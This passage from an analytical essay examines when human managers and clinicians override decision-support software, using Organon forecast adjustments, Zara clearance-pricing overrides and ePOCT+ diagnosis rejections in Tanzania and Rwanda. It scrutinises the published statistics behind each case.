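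If managers know something useful but exaggerate its effect, averaging their forecast with the program's should help. *A Manager's Perspective on Combining Expert and Model-based Forecasts*, which calculated the best weights for thirty-seven managers, found that a combination was almost always the most accurate forecast. This is weaker evidence if the researchers chose the weights using the same sales they used to judge accuracy, since a combination could then hardly be less accurate than either forecast alone. The differences between managers are more informative. In a version of the study with about fifty managers, *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts*, Franses and Legerstee (2011) found that the forecasts of managers who had more experience, and of those who departed only modestly from the program, deserved the most weight.

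The best weights for averaging the program's forecast with the manager's moved toward fifty-fifty as actual sales fell between the two more often, which is called bracketing. If the program forecasts 900 packs, the manager forecasts 1,100 and sales are 1,000, the errors cancel and the average is right. If both forecasts are too low, the average can't be more accurate than the better one. A head office could therefore give each country manager's forecast a different weight, based on past results, and still let all of them make adjustments.

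### What went with good adjustments

Smaller adjustments went with better accuracy at both the one-month and six-month horizons. Franses and Legerstee also concluded that very large adjustments could sometimes help, because the harm from increasing an adjustment appeared to level off and then reverse, but their coefficients give little support to this. One month ahead, predicted accuracy falls until the adjustment reaches about thirteen times the program's forecast, and returns to its no-adjustment level only at about twenty-seven times. The largest average adjustment in the data was twenty-four times. Six months ahead, accuracy returns to that level at about twelve times, and the largest adjustment was about ten times. The apparent benefit of very large adjustments probably comes from a few extreme pairs bending the fitted curve.

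Contrary to the researchers' expectations, for adjustments of the same measured size, forecasts one month ahead were more accurate when λ was further from 1, which indicates greater distrust of the program. This may be because of how they measured adjustments. The manager in the earlier example, who left 1,000 packs unchanged, has a measured adjustment of 60% only because her λ is 0.4. The regression predicts lower accuracy for her because of this adjustment, but the term for distance from λ = 1 offsets most of that effect. The result is therefore poor evidence that managers should distrust the program.

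The later study of plain differences avoids this difficulty. Among pairs without extremely large errors, the manager's error was about 8% larger when the difference between the two forecasts was 10% larger. But the study did not subtract the program's error from the manager's. Products with erratic sales would tend to produce both large disagreements and large errors, even if the manager's changes were sensible. De Bruijn and Franses cite a study by Fildes and colleagues of four other companies, where large adjustments tended to improve accuracy and upward adjustments to reduce it. Managers at Organon changed almost every forecast, while those at the other companies perhaps made large changes mainly when they had definite news.

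If an adjustment reflects news, such as a new tax or a competitor running out of stock, past data should not predict it. At Organon, past data predicted about 44% of the variation in the size of adjustments and, to some extent, also predicted their direction. In forecasts made one month ahead, managers whose adjustments were more predictable were less likely to contribute useful information about sales. This fits the earlier finding that a manager's previous adjustments mattered more than the program's recent errors, and suggests that some offices had settled into a routine.

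The predictable part of the managers' adjustments might still have been useful if managers were repeatedly supplying something the model lacked, because the company could then have added the missing variable to the program. Franses and Legerstee (2013) tested whether past expert knowledge would improve the statistical models in *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?* On average, that knowledge did not appear to correspond to variables the models systematically left out.

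Double counting is another possible cause of predictable adjustments. If a medicine sells unusually well in March, the program raises its April forecast, and the manager, looking at the same March sales, then raises it again. Franses and Legerstee (2007), in *Dynamics of expert adjustment to model-based forecast*, thought that Organon's managers might be doing this. The main study measured double counting by the persistence of adjustments from one month to the next, which averaged 0.46. But persistence has other causes too, such as a local sales campaign that lasts half a year, and it did not predict how useful or accurate the managers' contributions were. Double counting should also make managers' additions rise when the program's forecast rises, but Legerstee and colleagues mostly found the opposite. The evidence for habit is therefore much stronger than the evidence for double counting.

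### Different managers or different markets

Most countries had only one or two managers, so apparent differences between countries could easily come from the individual managers. Legerstee and Franses (2007), in *Competence and confidence effects in experts' forecast adjustments*, found that younger and older managers adjusted more than middle-aged ones, and that women adjusted less than men unless they had more experience. Age, sex and experience may well matter, but the managers were spread over thirty-seven countries, so these patterns could also reflect differences between the countries where the company happened to employ people of different ages and sexes.

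Managers may also have had different goals from the program, which was designed to keep squared errors small. In *Evaluating Econometric Models and Expert Intuition*, a doctoral thesis that uses the same company's data, Legerstee (2012) found that managers behaved as if forecasting too little was worse than forecasting too much. Some upward adjustment makes sense for a manager who would have to explain an empty pharmacy shelf. The consequences of running out presumably vary between countries, so two equally competent managers could have good reason to adjust by different amounts, and the more cautious one would look worse if they were judged only on accuracy.

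De Bruijn and Franses looked for different kinds of forecasters at a pharmaceutical company based in Germany, using three-month-ahead forecasts from 2009 to May 2012. They had data on 11,432 products, but many series were short or contained errors. Sometimes the forecast was in thousands of units and actual sales were in millions. If missed, such a mismatch would look like an enormous forecasting error, and one between the two forecasts would look like an enormous override. After two months of cleaning, 2,472 products and 67 forecasters remained, with one forecaster for each product in a country.

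The researchers used a statistical model to group the forecasters by how their adjustments related to their errors. About 31% fell into one group and 69% into the other. The smaller group's errors were typically about 21% larger than those of the company's forecasting system, and the larger group's were about 11% larger. Adjustments that were 10% larger were associated with errors 6.5% larger in the smaller group and 4.5% larger in the other. Head office might therefore gain most by asking the smaller group to make smaller adjustments, though the study is descriptive and cannot show that this would improve their accuracy.

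It is doubtful that the two groups represent two types of people. The usual statistical criteria favored three or six groups, but the researchers settled on two because the additional groups contained very few forecasters. None of the forecasters' recorded characteristics explained which group they belonged to. The smaller group also had harder work. The system's own errors on its products were about 40% larger, and its members handled an average of 52 products each, compared with 30 in the larger group. Since the forecasters worked for particular countries, the grouping may reflect differences between markets as much as differences between people.

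### Feedback from head office

In September 2007, Organon's head office brought the managers in for feedback and training. The managers saw statistics on how they had been adjusting the forecasts and how accurate they had been, and they learned more about how the program worked. Legerstee and Franses compared the forecasts of twenty-one managers, each in a different country, over the thirteen months before the session and the three months after it.

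The managers changed their behavior only modestly after the session. The share of forecasts they left alone rose from under 0.3% to 1.6%, and the share they raised fell from 57.1% to 53.6%. About a quarter of their forecasts still differed from the program's by more than 25%. Their adjustments also varied less. This could mean that the offices became more alike, but the figure pools all the forecasts, so it could equally mean that each manager became steadier.

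Legerstee and Franses call the gain in accuracy substantial, which seems too strong. Before the session, managers' errors exceeded the program's by an average of 1.8% of actual sales, and afterwards by 0.2%, but the change was not statistically significant. Measured in units sold, the improvement came close to significance (p = 0.066). The study also had no comparison group of managers who missed the session, and the three months afterwards fell in autumn and early winter, when sales may have been easier or harder to predict. Another company took over Organon in 2008 and many of the managers left, so the researchers could not follow them for longer.

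## Country managers overriding recommended prices at Zara

It is harder to tell whether an override helped at Zara than at Organon. Organon's managers adjusted forecasts, which could be checked against later sales. Zara's country managers set prices, and nobody can observe what a skirt would have earned at the price its manager rejected. But Zara's records cover two kinds of site with different rules for using the same software, and they show what happened when the company tried to get managers to follow the recommended prices more often.

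### The weekly pricing decision

Zara holds a clearance sale after each of its two seasons, usually for ten to twelve weeks. Each week the country manager, supported by a small pricing committee, decides which prices to cut. Garments of the same type that had the same regular price, such as all the basic tops that sold for €19.95, get the same clearance price. Zara calls a set of garments with one clearance price a category. A category's price can stay the same or fall, and once two categories reach the same price they share it for the rest of the sale. The winter 2010 sale started with more than 200 categories across twenty groups of women's clothing.

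Before the software, managers relied on weekly reports that showed how many weeks each category's stock would last if it kept selling at the current rate. If the stock would outlast the sale, they usually cut the price. They also cut prices to merge categories, which left them with fewer decisions the following week. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

Zara introduced software to replace this rule of thumb and maximize revenue, even if some stock went unsold. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) explains that the software forecast each garment's sales at each possible price from the size of the original order, the garment's age, recent sales, remaining stock and the discount. It then searched for the combination of prices over the remaining weeks that would bring in the most revenue, counting the low price that wholesale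 buyers would pay for leftovers. Zara used only the current week's prices, and the software recalculated the next week with the latest sales.

Suppose 500 skirts remain, the sale has four weeks to run, and 100 skirts sell each week at €20. The stock would last five weeks, so under the old rule the manager would cut the price. Selling all 500 at €15 would bring in €7,500. At €20, 400 would sell for €8,000, and selling the other 100 to a wholesaler would add a little more. The software would recommend keeping the price at €20, which would look wrong to a manager used to setting prices by the remaining stock.

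Managers could enter a different price and see a new revenue forecast. But the designers had modeled the screen on the old reports, so stock figures and run-out times remained prominent. Managers' incentive pay was proportional to the revenue they generated, and Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

### Winter 2010 in 56 countries

Managers followed the recommendations much less often than Zara had expected. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca give these figures for the winter 2010 sale.

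| Manager's decision | 34 countries with company-owned stores | 22 franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The odds of an override were 0.390 / 0.610 = 0.64 in the own-store countries and 0.536 / 0.464 = 1.16 in the franchise countries. The odds were thus about 1.8 times as high in the franchise countries, not adjusted for differences in stock or demand.

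Franchise managers departed from the software's recommendations more often than own-store managers only because they more often set lower prices than it recommended. They set higher prices than recommended slightly less often. They seem to have had a stronger preference for cutting prices rather than a simple distrust of the software, which would be expected to cause more departures in both directions. Across all countries, the software's median recommended price cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%.

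The franchises also differed more from one another than the own-store countries did. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *E-Companion to Believing in Analytics*, fitted a multilevel logistic model that allowed for run-out time, number of categories, week and product group. Their estimates imply a between-country variance of about 0.08 among own-store countries (a median odds ratio of about 1.3) and 0.35 among franchise countries (about 1.8). Two randomly chosen franchise countries typically differed about as much as the franchise group differed from the own-store group. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few countries, but the own-store managers clearly behaved more alike. Every own-store country had higher adherence than the franchise average.

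### Explanations for the gap

Only own-store managers had to use the software, so some of the franchises' overrides may be prices that managers set without consulting it. The records contain the recommended and final prices, but they don't show whether a manager had chosen a price before seeing the recommendation. Some of the franchises' adherence may also be coincidence, since a manager who never looked at the recommendation would still match it if the software recommended no change and the manager made none.

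The own-store managers worked in one building, whereas each franchise company had only a representative at headquarters. This could explain why the own-store managers had such similar override rates. But they also shared an employer and had to use the software, and either could have made their rates similar.

Both groups responded to the old stock measure in almost the same way. Each extra week that a category's stock would last raised the chance of an override by 0.91 percentage points in own-store countries and 0.98 points in franchise countries. This is good evidence that the old rule of thumb survived in both groups. The similar response doesn't explain the gap between them, unless franchises had more slow-selling stock.

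Own-store and franchise managers responded differently to a heavier workload, which Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca measured by the number of categories in a product group compared with the average for that week. Each additional category raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points in own-store countries and lowered it by 1.5 points in franchise countries. The researchers suggest that own-store managers returned to their old habit of merging categories to save work, and may have felt a need to prove themselves in front of colleagues. They suggest that franchise managers left more of the work to the software.

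The evidence for the franchise half of this explanation is weak. In Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's additional checks, the own-store effect was statistically significant however they allowed for differences between countries, but the franchise effect was significant in only one of four versions. The number of categories also depends on the manager's earlier decisions. A manager who had overridden the software to merge categories would have fewer left, so overriding could go with a small number of categories even if nobody was using the software to save effort. A franchise company that ran several countries could also be very busy in a week when each country had few categories.

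Incentives may also matter. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner note that advice can succeed only to the extent that the adviser and the person deciding share the same goals. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that mismatched costs or incentives did not drive the overrides at Zara. That is easier to accept for managers employed by Zara than for separate companies, which might have had less storage space or worse terms for selling leftovers. For such a company, a deeper price cut could make business sense.

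Individual managers probably differed too. The doctoral dissertation *Essays on Social and Behavioral Aspects of Apparel Supply Chains* models the prices Zara's managers chose before the software arrived. It found that some managers were more averse to losses than others, though the result is preliminary and based on a very small dataset.

The data cannot separate these explanations for the gap. In every own-store country, the software was compulsory, the manager worked at headquarters, and Zara was the employer. None of these was true in any franchise country. A country that changed from a franchise to company-owned stores but kept the same manager would help separate the explanations, as would a franchise that made the software compulsory. Without such cases, the 1.8 odds ratio describes the combined effect of all the differences between the groups.

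### Two changes to the screen

Zara tried to raise adherence by drawing managers' attention from stock to revenue. Before the summer 2011 sale, it added the company's main measure of clearance performance to the screen:

revenue measure = 100 × clearance revenue / value of the starting stock at regular prices

A country that sold all its stock at half price would score 50. The software was in effect already maximizing this measure, because the starting stock is fixed once the sale begins. Managers could now see their score so far for each product group.

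Before the summer 2012 sale, Zara began also showing managers their own score for the same product group in the same week of the previous year. A manager who sees only a score of 43 may not know whether it is good, but seeing last year's 47 as well shows that revenue is behind. Managers could always compare the old measure, run-out time, with the end of the sale, but they had had no similar reference point for the revenue measure.

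Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca estimated the effects by subtracting the change in own-store adherence from the change in franchise adherence over the same period. Showing the score alone had no clear effect, with estimates of only 1 to 2 percentage points. After Zara added the previous year's score, franchise adherence rose by 9.4 to 9.6 points relative to own-store countries.

Franchise managers also became about 21 percentage points less likely, relative to own-store managers, to cut a price that the software recommended leaving unchanged. At least half of the recommendations in winter 2010 were to leave the price unchanged, so this drop could account for the whole rise in adherence. Managers had apparently stopped making some of the price cuts that the old rule encouraged, as Zara had intended.

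By winter 2013, countries' adherence rates were higher and closer together than in winter 2010, and the franchises had largely caught up with the own-store countries. Average adherence was still below 70%. The researchers chart the country averages but do not estimate the between-country variance for 2013, so the size of the narrowing is unclear.

### Whether the reference point caused the rise

Zara made each change in every country at once, so no franchises kept the old screen for comparison. The own-store managers are an imperfect comparison group because they had helped design the changes. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, they were also already considering the revenue measure before it appeared on the screen. If the reference point helped them too, subtracting their change in adherence from the franchises' change would understate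 its effect on the franchises. The result could instead be too high if franchise adherence was rising for another reason, such as growing familiarity with the software or pressure from headquarters.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found nearly the same result when they used only countries that already had the software, so the arrival of new, more willing countries does not explain it. Both changes came just before a summer sale, but a simple seasonal pattern is unlikely because franchise adherence did not rise in the same way in summer 2013, when the screen stayed the same.

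They also compared each of 21 franchise countries with a weighted mix of own-store countries, a method known as synthetic control. They chose the weights to match the franchise's earlier adherence, experience with the software, number of stores and some national statistics. With controls for country and sale, the estimated effect of the reference point fell to 3.9 points. This estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, because many franchises had started with lower adherence than any own-store country, so no mix of those countries could match them. Still, the size of the effect is uncertain, since it more than halved under another reasonable comparison, and the researchers do not claim that their estimates are causal.

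The researchers divided managers into quarters by their adherence before the reference point appeared. Among franchise managers, adherence rose by 15.3 points in the lowest quarter and 5.5 in the next, hardly changed in the third, and fell by 4.7 in the highest. These results seem to suggest that the reference point helped most where adherence was lowest, but that interpretation needs particular caution.

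Regression to the mean would also produce this pattern. A manager's adherence in any period reflects both habit and passing circumstances, such as an unusual run of stock. Some managers will be in the lowest or highest quarter only because of such circumstances, and their adherence will tend to return to its usual level even if the screen stays the same. A similar pattern appeared when Zara first showed the revenue measure, which had no clear effect on average. Adherence fell by 16.1 points in the highest quarter of franchises and rose by 5.3 in the lowest, although the rise was not statistically significant. Both changes were much smaller when the researchers compared only the sales immediately before and after.

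However, regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the average rise. Countries were classed as franchises based on whether Zara owned the stores, not on their adherence in one season, and franchise adherence had been low in all three sales before the reference point appeared. Regression to the mean also doesn't make a whole group of countries more alike, because as some managers move away from the extremes, others move toward them. The reference point probably raised franchise adherence somewhat, but there is little support for the claim that it worked best on the least compliant managers.

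Even if the reference point worked, the study can't show that it would work alone, because managers already had a year to get used to the revenue measure. Zara could have tested this by introducing both numbers for some product groups and only the score for others. It had used a similar design for the software itself.

### Whether higher adherence was better

The best evidence that following the software paid off comes from a pilot in Belgium and Ireland from January to March 2009. In Belgium, Zara used the software to price twelve groups of women's clothing and the manual process for the other eight. In Ireland it did the opposite. Seven other western European countries, including Spain and France, used the manual process throughout.

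Caro and Gallien judged the results by the same revenue measure that Zara later put on the screen. In Belgium the twelve groups scored 0.5 points higher than the eight, while in the seven other countries they scored 2.2 points lower. The software's estimated gain in Belgium was therefore 2.7 points. In Ireland it was 2.6, or 3.1 without one product group for which the team had often rejected the software's prices. The average of 2.7 and 3.1 is 2.9 points. Since Zara's usual score was about 50, this amounts to 5.8% more clearance revenue.

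Leaving out that product group slightly overstates the software's benefit, because an organization that lets people override a system will always have some groups like it. With the group included, the gain is about 5.3%.

The Irish result would not be convincing by itself. The same calculation for 2007, when Zara still set all prices manually, gives an apparent gain of 2.3 points in Ireland and an apparent loss of 1.7 in Belgium. These errors largely cancel when averaged, because the two countries used the software for opposite groups. The average was 0.2 points in 2006 and 0.3 in 2007, compared with about 2.65 in the pilot. It is therefore fairly likely that the software increased revenue, but a test in two countries leaves the size of the gain uncertain.

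During the pilot, the manual process continued alongside the software. Whenever the two prices differed, the pricing committee and the country manager discussed which to use, and they nearly always chose the software's price. Their choices support following the recommendations most of the time, but cannot show that the few rejections were mistakes.

Some of those rejections had a questionable basis. For one product group in Ireland, the team thought the software's prices were too cautious and used the manual ones. The software's demand forecast for those manual prices then turned out to be 35% too high. The team took this one error as a sign that the software had been recommending high prices because it overestimated demand, and in the following weeks they chose the manual price for that group whenever the two differed.

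IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that, after the worldwide launch, managers who deviated more often from the recommended prices achieved less revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that the revenue measure improved overall as adherence rose between winter 2010 and winter 2013. Both findings fit the pilot's results but add little to them. In a country with steady demand, the software's prices would probably look more sensible and the stock would be easier to sell, so adherence and revenue would both be higher there even if overriding did no harm. Better stock planning or stronger demand could also have improved revenue over the three years.

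Upward and downward overrides may have had different effects. Many of the cuts below the recommended price may have been unnecessary, since the manual process in the pilot tended to sell more of the stock in Ireland but earn less from it. Prices above the recommendation made up about a sixth of own-store decisions. Some may have come from the old rule, under which a category that was about to sell out needed no price cut. Others may have come from managers who knew about a local trend or holiday that the software had missed. If Zara had discouraged both kinds of override equally, it might have lost some useful corrections along with the unnecessary price cuts.

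## Clinicians accepting and rejecting decision support in different countries and hospitals

Unlike Zara, which gave every country the same pricing software, developers of clinical tools often adapt them for each country. Hospitals then change the settings again, so two sites can have different override rates partly because their clinicians see different output. The published figures for ePOCT+ in Tanzania and Rwanda are detailed enough to estimate the size of this effect.

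### How ePOCT+ reaches a diagnosis

ePOCT+ takes a health worker through a consultation in a fixed order: the child's details, basic measurements, medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests, and finally diagnoses and treatments. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* gives a simple example of the tool's rules, in which diarrhea that has lasted less than fourteen days leads directly to a diagnosis of acute diarrhea. Other rules depend on a test. For some children with a cough, a finger-prick test for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, helps decide between viral and bacterial pneumonia, and so whether the child should get an antibiotic.

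Workers can reject the diagnoses that the algorithm proposes and add others. *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite* (Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues, 2023) presents the option to reject as new among similar tools. The developers worried that clinicians who followed an algorithm blindly would neglect their own observations, so they expected some rejections and planned to learn from them.

Tanzania and Rwanda ran different versions of the algorithm. The developers wrote the Tanzanian version first, and small teams that included national child-health experts then adapted it for Rwanda and three other countries. *ePOCT+ Rwanda* (von Kalckreuth, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Rwandan team adjusted the content to local diseases, national guidelines and the medicines that health centers stock. The Rwandan version covers 57 diagnoses for infants under two months and 144 for older children,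 and the team kept making small changes while clinics were using it.

The reviewers also differed, with nurses seeing the children in Rwandan health centers and clinical officers doing most of this work in Tanzania. Clinical officers have two or three years of clinical training after secondary school but are not physicians.

### The gap between Tanzania and Rwanda

*Clinical acceptance of a digital health clinical decision support algorithm for children* covers 27,593 new consultations at 20 facilities in Tanzania and 16 in Rwanda between December 2021 and October 2022. The developers then revised the algorithm and measured acceptance again from October 2023 until late 2024.

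| Age group and period | Accepted in Tanzania | Accepted in Rwanda | Odds ratio for rejection, Rwanda against Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months to 14 years, before revisions | 94.1% | 67.2% | 7.8 |
| 2 months to 14 years, after revisions | 91.9% | 72.9% | 4.2 |
| Under 2 months, before revisions | 61.5% | 45.3% | 1.9 |
| Under 2 months, after revisions | 84.1% | 42.0% | 7.3 |

The first odds ratio compares Rwandan odds of 0.328 / 0.672 = 0.49 with Tanzanian odds of 0.059 / 0.941 = 0.063. None of the ratios adjusts for differences in the children or in the diagnoses the algorithm proposed. They are also less certain than they would be if the 27,593 consultations were independent, because a much smaller number of health workers made the decisions, each with their own habits.

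Some of the gap in rejection rates comes from differences in what the algorithm suggested. Among children aged two months and over, it suggested possible tuberculosis in 13% of Rwandan consultations and 0.5% of Tanzanian ones. Because workers in both countries rejected most of these suggestions, Rwanda would have had the higher rejection rate even if its nurses had treated every suggestion as Tanzanian workers did.

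The size of this effect can be estimated from the study's supplement. Eight diagnoses for this age group were among the ten most often rejected in both countries.

| Proposed diagnosis | Rejected in Tanzania | Rejected in Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and screening | 827 of 14,716 (5.6%) | 5,146 of 11,201 (45.9%) |
| Common cold | 82 of 6,943 (1.2%) | 438 of 5,000 (8.8%) |
| Mild or moderate anemia | 166 of 2,285 (7.3%) | 248 of 1,173 (21.1%) |
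| Non-severe abdominal condition | 99 of 1,828 (5.4%) | 316 of 2,028 (15.6%) |
| Moderate malnutrition | 287 of 1,060 (27.1%) | 767 of 1,171 (65.5%) |
| Viral pneumonia | 54 of 752 (7.2%) | 359 of 1,368 (26.2%) |
| Uncomplicated severe acute malnutrition | 48 of 137 (35.0%) | 165 of 248 (66.5%) |
| Suspicion of tuberculosis | 47 of 68 (69.1%) | 1,348 of 1,501 (89.8%) |

Across all eight diagnoses, Tanzanian workers rejected 5.8% of proposals and Rwandan workers rejected 37.1%. If the Rwandan workers had rejected each diagnosis at the Tanzanian rate, they would have rejected 10.2% overall. Differences in how often each diagnosis was proposed therefore account for about 4 of the 31 percentage points between the countries. The other 27 arise because workers in the two countries responded differently to diagnoses with the same name.

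More than half of the Rwandan rejections in the table concern "Prevention and screening", which isn't an illness. The algorithm proposed it in nearly every consultation in both countries, so it seems to have worked as a routine reminder. Rwandan nurses may have rejected it because they had no time for it, or because nobody had told them to accept it. For the other seven diagnoses, the rejection rate is 29.2% in Rwanda and 6.0% in the other country. Differences in how often the algorithm proposed each diagnosis, mostly tuberculosis, explain over a third of that gap. Rwandan nurses still disagreed with the algorithm about illnesses far more often, but the overall rate of 33% exaggerates how often they did so.

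This calculation assumes that a diagnosis means the same thing in both countries. It may not, because the Rwandan team could change the criteria for a diagnosis. A Rwandan child whose measurements suggest malnutrition may also be less ill than a Tanzanian child with the same diagnosis, or may have been measured badly.

### Why health workers rejected diagnoses

The researchers interviewed thirteen health workers and found three main reasons for rejecting a diagnosis: it conflicted with the worker's own judgment of the child, the worker misunderstood it, or accepting it would have meant sending the child to a hospital. All thirteen worked in Tanzania, and ten were clinical officers. Their answers help explain rejections in general but are weak evidence about why nurses in Rwanda rejected so many more diagnoses.

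Malnutrition is the clearest case of the algorithm conflicting with the worker's own judgment. In Tan (2023), *Optimizing Clinical Algorithms using Healthcare Worker “Feedback Data”*, a set of slides on the early results, one worker said, "I would mostly rely on the clinical appearance of the child". Another blamed the measurements of height, weight and arm circumference. That complaint may well have been justified, at least in Rwanda. *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers* reports on 188 consultations observed there, in which staff measured weight incorrectly in 70% of children, arm circumference in 69% and height in 54%. Reception staff with little training took most of these measurements. The researchers had chosen the ten health centers with the most irregular data, so measurements at the average center were probably better. Still, a nurse who rejected a malnutrition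 diagnosis in one of these ten centers may often have been right, even though the algorithm had applied its rules correctly to the numbers entered.

Misunderstanding is hard to identify because local knowledge and a misreading of the output can both contribute to the same override. The label "Suspected malaria" meant that no malaria test was available, and the developers thought workers had misread it. But one worker in Tan's slides said he would reject the diagnosis for a child who had not traveled, because there is less malaria in the Mbeya region. His reasoning about how likely malaria is was sensible, but it didn't address what the label was meant to convey, which was that the child still needed a test.

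The third reason, reluctance to refer, matters most for safety. Workers rejected the diagnosis of severe pneumonia in 15 of 71 cases in Tanzania and 64 of 159 in Rwanda. Tan reports that 86% of the children in these rejected cases were cured by day seven, but this doesn't show that the algorithm was too cautious, because the slides give no recovery rate for children whose diagnosis was accepted. In 35 of the 79 rejected cases, a blood oxygen level below 90% had triggered the diagnosis. While developing the tool, Tan and colleagues had found that such a level was a good predictor that a child would not recover as expected. Some of these rejections were therefore probably dangerous, unless the oxygen readings were wrong.

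### How the revisions changed the gap

In response to a study that had found a large difference between the countries, the developers considered twenty-two changes to the algorithm. Tanzania adopted eighteen of them and Rwanda adopted eight of those eighteen, so the two versions differed more than before.

Some recorded rejections helped to correct the algorithm. It originally counted a parent's report of fever as a sign of severe infection in young infants, and some workers rejected the diagnosis because the infant had no fever in the clinic. Outcomes were the same with or without reported fever, so both countries dropped that criterion and counted only a measured fever.

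Before the revisions, for nearly every infant under two months, the algorithm showed workers a statement that HIV was unlikely. Tanzanian workers rejected this statement half the time and Rwandan workers 80% of the time. Among each country's ten most rejected diagnoses for this age group, it accounted for 40% of rejections in Tanzania and 54% in Rwanda. Only Tanzania removed the statement, so part of the rise in Tanzanian acceptance from 61.5% to 84.1% came from its removal rather than from workers agreeing more with the algorithm.

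This also helps to explain why the odds ratio for young infants rose from 1.9 to 7.3. Rwandan nurses' acceptance rate had fallen by just 3 points, but head office staff who saw only the two odds ratios might conclude that the nurses had become much more distrustful. The later figures for this age group also come from only 244 consultations in Tanzania and 292 in Rwanda.

For older children, acceptance fell slightly in Tanzania after the revisions but rose by almost 6 points in Rwanda, where the algorithm had fewer changes. Nearly a year separated the two periods, the trials had ended, and no facility kept the old version for comparison. The revisions could explain the rise in Rwanda, but growing familiarity with the tool or a change of staff would explain it just as well.

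### Differences between facilities

The supplement gives rejections by country and by diagnosis but not by facility, so it can't be used to calculate the variance between sites. Other data from the same project suggest that facilities within each country differed widely in how they used the tool.

Workers could mark a measurement as "not feasible" and continue. In Tan's slides, Tanzanian workers did this for height in 76% of cases on average (range 3% to 97%), and Rwandan workers did so in 18% (range 0% to 43%). For blood oxygen, the ranges were 0% to 93% in Tanzania and 0% to 68% in Rwanda. The ranges are unlabeled but presumably run from the lowest facility to the highest. In the Rwandan study of clinical skills, two of the sixteen health centers had no unusual patterns in any of ten measures, and two others had them in eight.

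Antibiotic prescribing also varied between facilities. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen Rwandan health centers that used ePOCT+ with sixteen that did not yet have it. The paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.37 between health centers. If the usual formula for a yes-or-no outcome was used, this corresponds to a median odds ratio of about 3.8, so a child's chance of receiving an antibiotic would depend heavily on the center. But in a comparison of the second group of centers before and after it received the tool, the intraclass correlation was only 0.09, or a median odds ratio of about 1.7. The large difference between these estimates is a reason not to rely on either. Both also measure variation in prescribing, which is only partly a response to the algorithm.

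### Acceptance and benefit

The tool reduced antibiotic prescribing by almost the same amount in both countries, even though workers responded to its proposed diagnoses so differently that one might have expected a much larger reduction in Tanzania.

*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that randomly assigned forty Tanzanian health facilities to ePOCT+ or usual care. Health workers prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of consultations with the tool and 70.1% without it. In the Rwandan trial, which did not assign centers at random, the figures were 24.5% and 70.5%. Similar shares of children failed to recover with and without the tool: 3.7% and 3.8% in Tanzania, and 14.0% and 12.8% in Rwanda. Both results fell within the limits the researchers had set in advance for calling the tool no worse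 than usual care.

Most rejections probably had little to do with antibiotics. A nurse who dismisses "Prevention and screening" and accepts "Common cold" has rejected half of the algorithm's proposals but still prescribed in line with it. The rejection rate left out most of the overrides that mattered for antibiotics. Kulinkina and colleagues found that Rwandan workers rarely rejected an antibiotic that ePOCT+ proposed, but about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were ones it had not proposed. Some workers may have reached the same result by changing the diagnosis. In the acceptance study, Rwandan workers had added the diagnosis themselves in 31% of bacterial pneumonia cases, compared with 9% in Tanzania. These added antibiotics and diagnoses are better evidence than the 33% rejection rate of whether oversight was undermining the tool's purpose.

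Rejection rates also leave out consultations in which the worker did not use the tool. Workers completed 76% of enrolled consultations in ePOCT+ in Tanzania and 75% in the first group of Rwandan centers. Rwandan nurses rejected far more of the tool's proposals but used it about as often. The remaining quarter probably includes consultations by some of the workers who trusted the tool least, and by many who were busy or already had to fill in two other sets of records.

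The antibiotic figures are probably too favorable, because they cover only completed consultations and rely on workers' own records. When Tan and colleagues assumed that every child whose consultation was not completed in the system had received an antibiotic, the reduction shrank from 46 to 34 percentage points in Tanzania and from 46 to 37 in Rwanda. In a separate Tanzanian trial, *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, research assistants observed consultations. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a systematic review, reports that the assistants saw workers prescribe antibiotics to 37.3% of children with ePOCT+ and 76.4% without it, a reduction of 39 points. This reduction is also large, but the figures are not directly comparable because the trial included only children aged two months to five years.

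Accepting more of the tool's diagnoses may still lead to better care. The facilities that received ePOCT+ also received new tests, extra training, regular mentoring, and feedback that let staff compare their prescribing with that of other facilities, all of which may have reduced prescribing even among workers who often rejected the tool's diagnoses. To find out whether acceptance improves care, researchers would have to compare facilities or workers within one country. But the two national averages are enough to show that the acceptance rate is no substitute for measuring benefit.

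### Concordance with Watson for Oncology

In earlier research, hospitals in several countries, including India, South Korea and China, compared the cancer treatments recommended by IBM's Watson for Oncology with the choices of their tumor boards, the groups of specialists who plan treatment together. Concordance, the share of cases in which the two agreed, resembles an acceptance rate but does not measure whether clinicians accepted the system's recommendations.

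In a typical concordance study, the board decided without seeing the program's recommendation, so the doctors had no chance to accept or override it. If they had seen it first, they might have followed it more often, or noticed an error and rejected it. Low concordance in one country could also mean that a recommended drug was unavailable there or that national guidelines favored another. High concordance does not show that either the board or the program was right. IBM has since discontinued the product, so these studies are mainly of historical interest.

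### Which drug alerts appear in US hospitals

American hospitals have a similar problem with warnings about dangerous drug interactions. A federal incentive program required electronic health records to check for interactions, but hospitals and software vendors largely decide which pairs of drugs set off an alert and what the prescriber sees.

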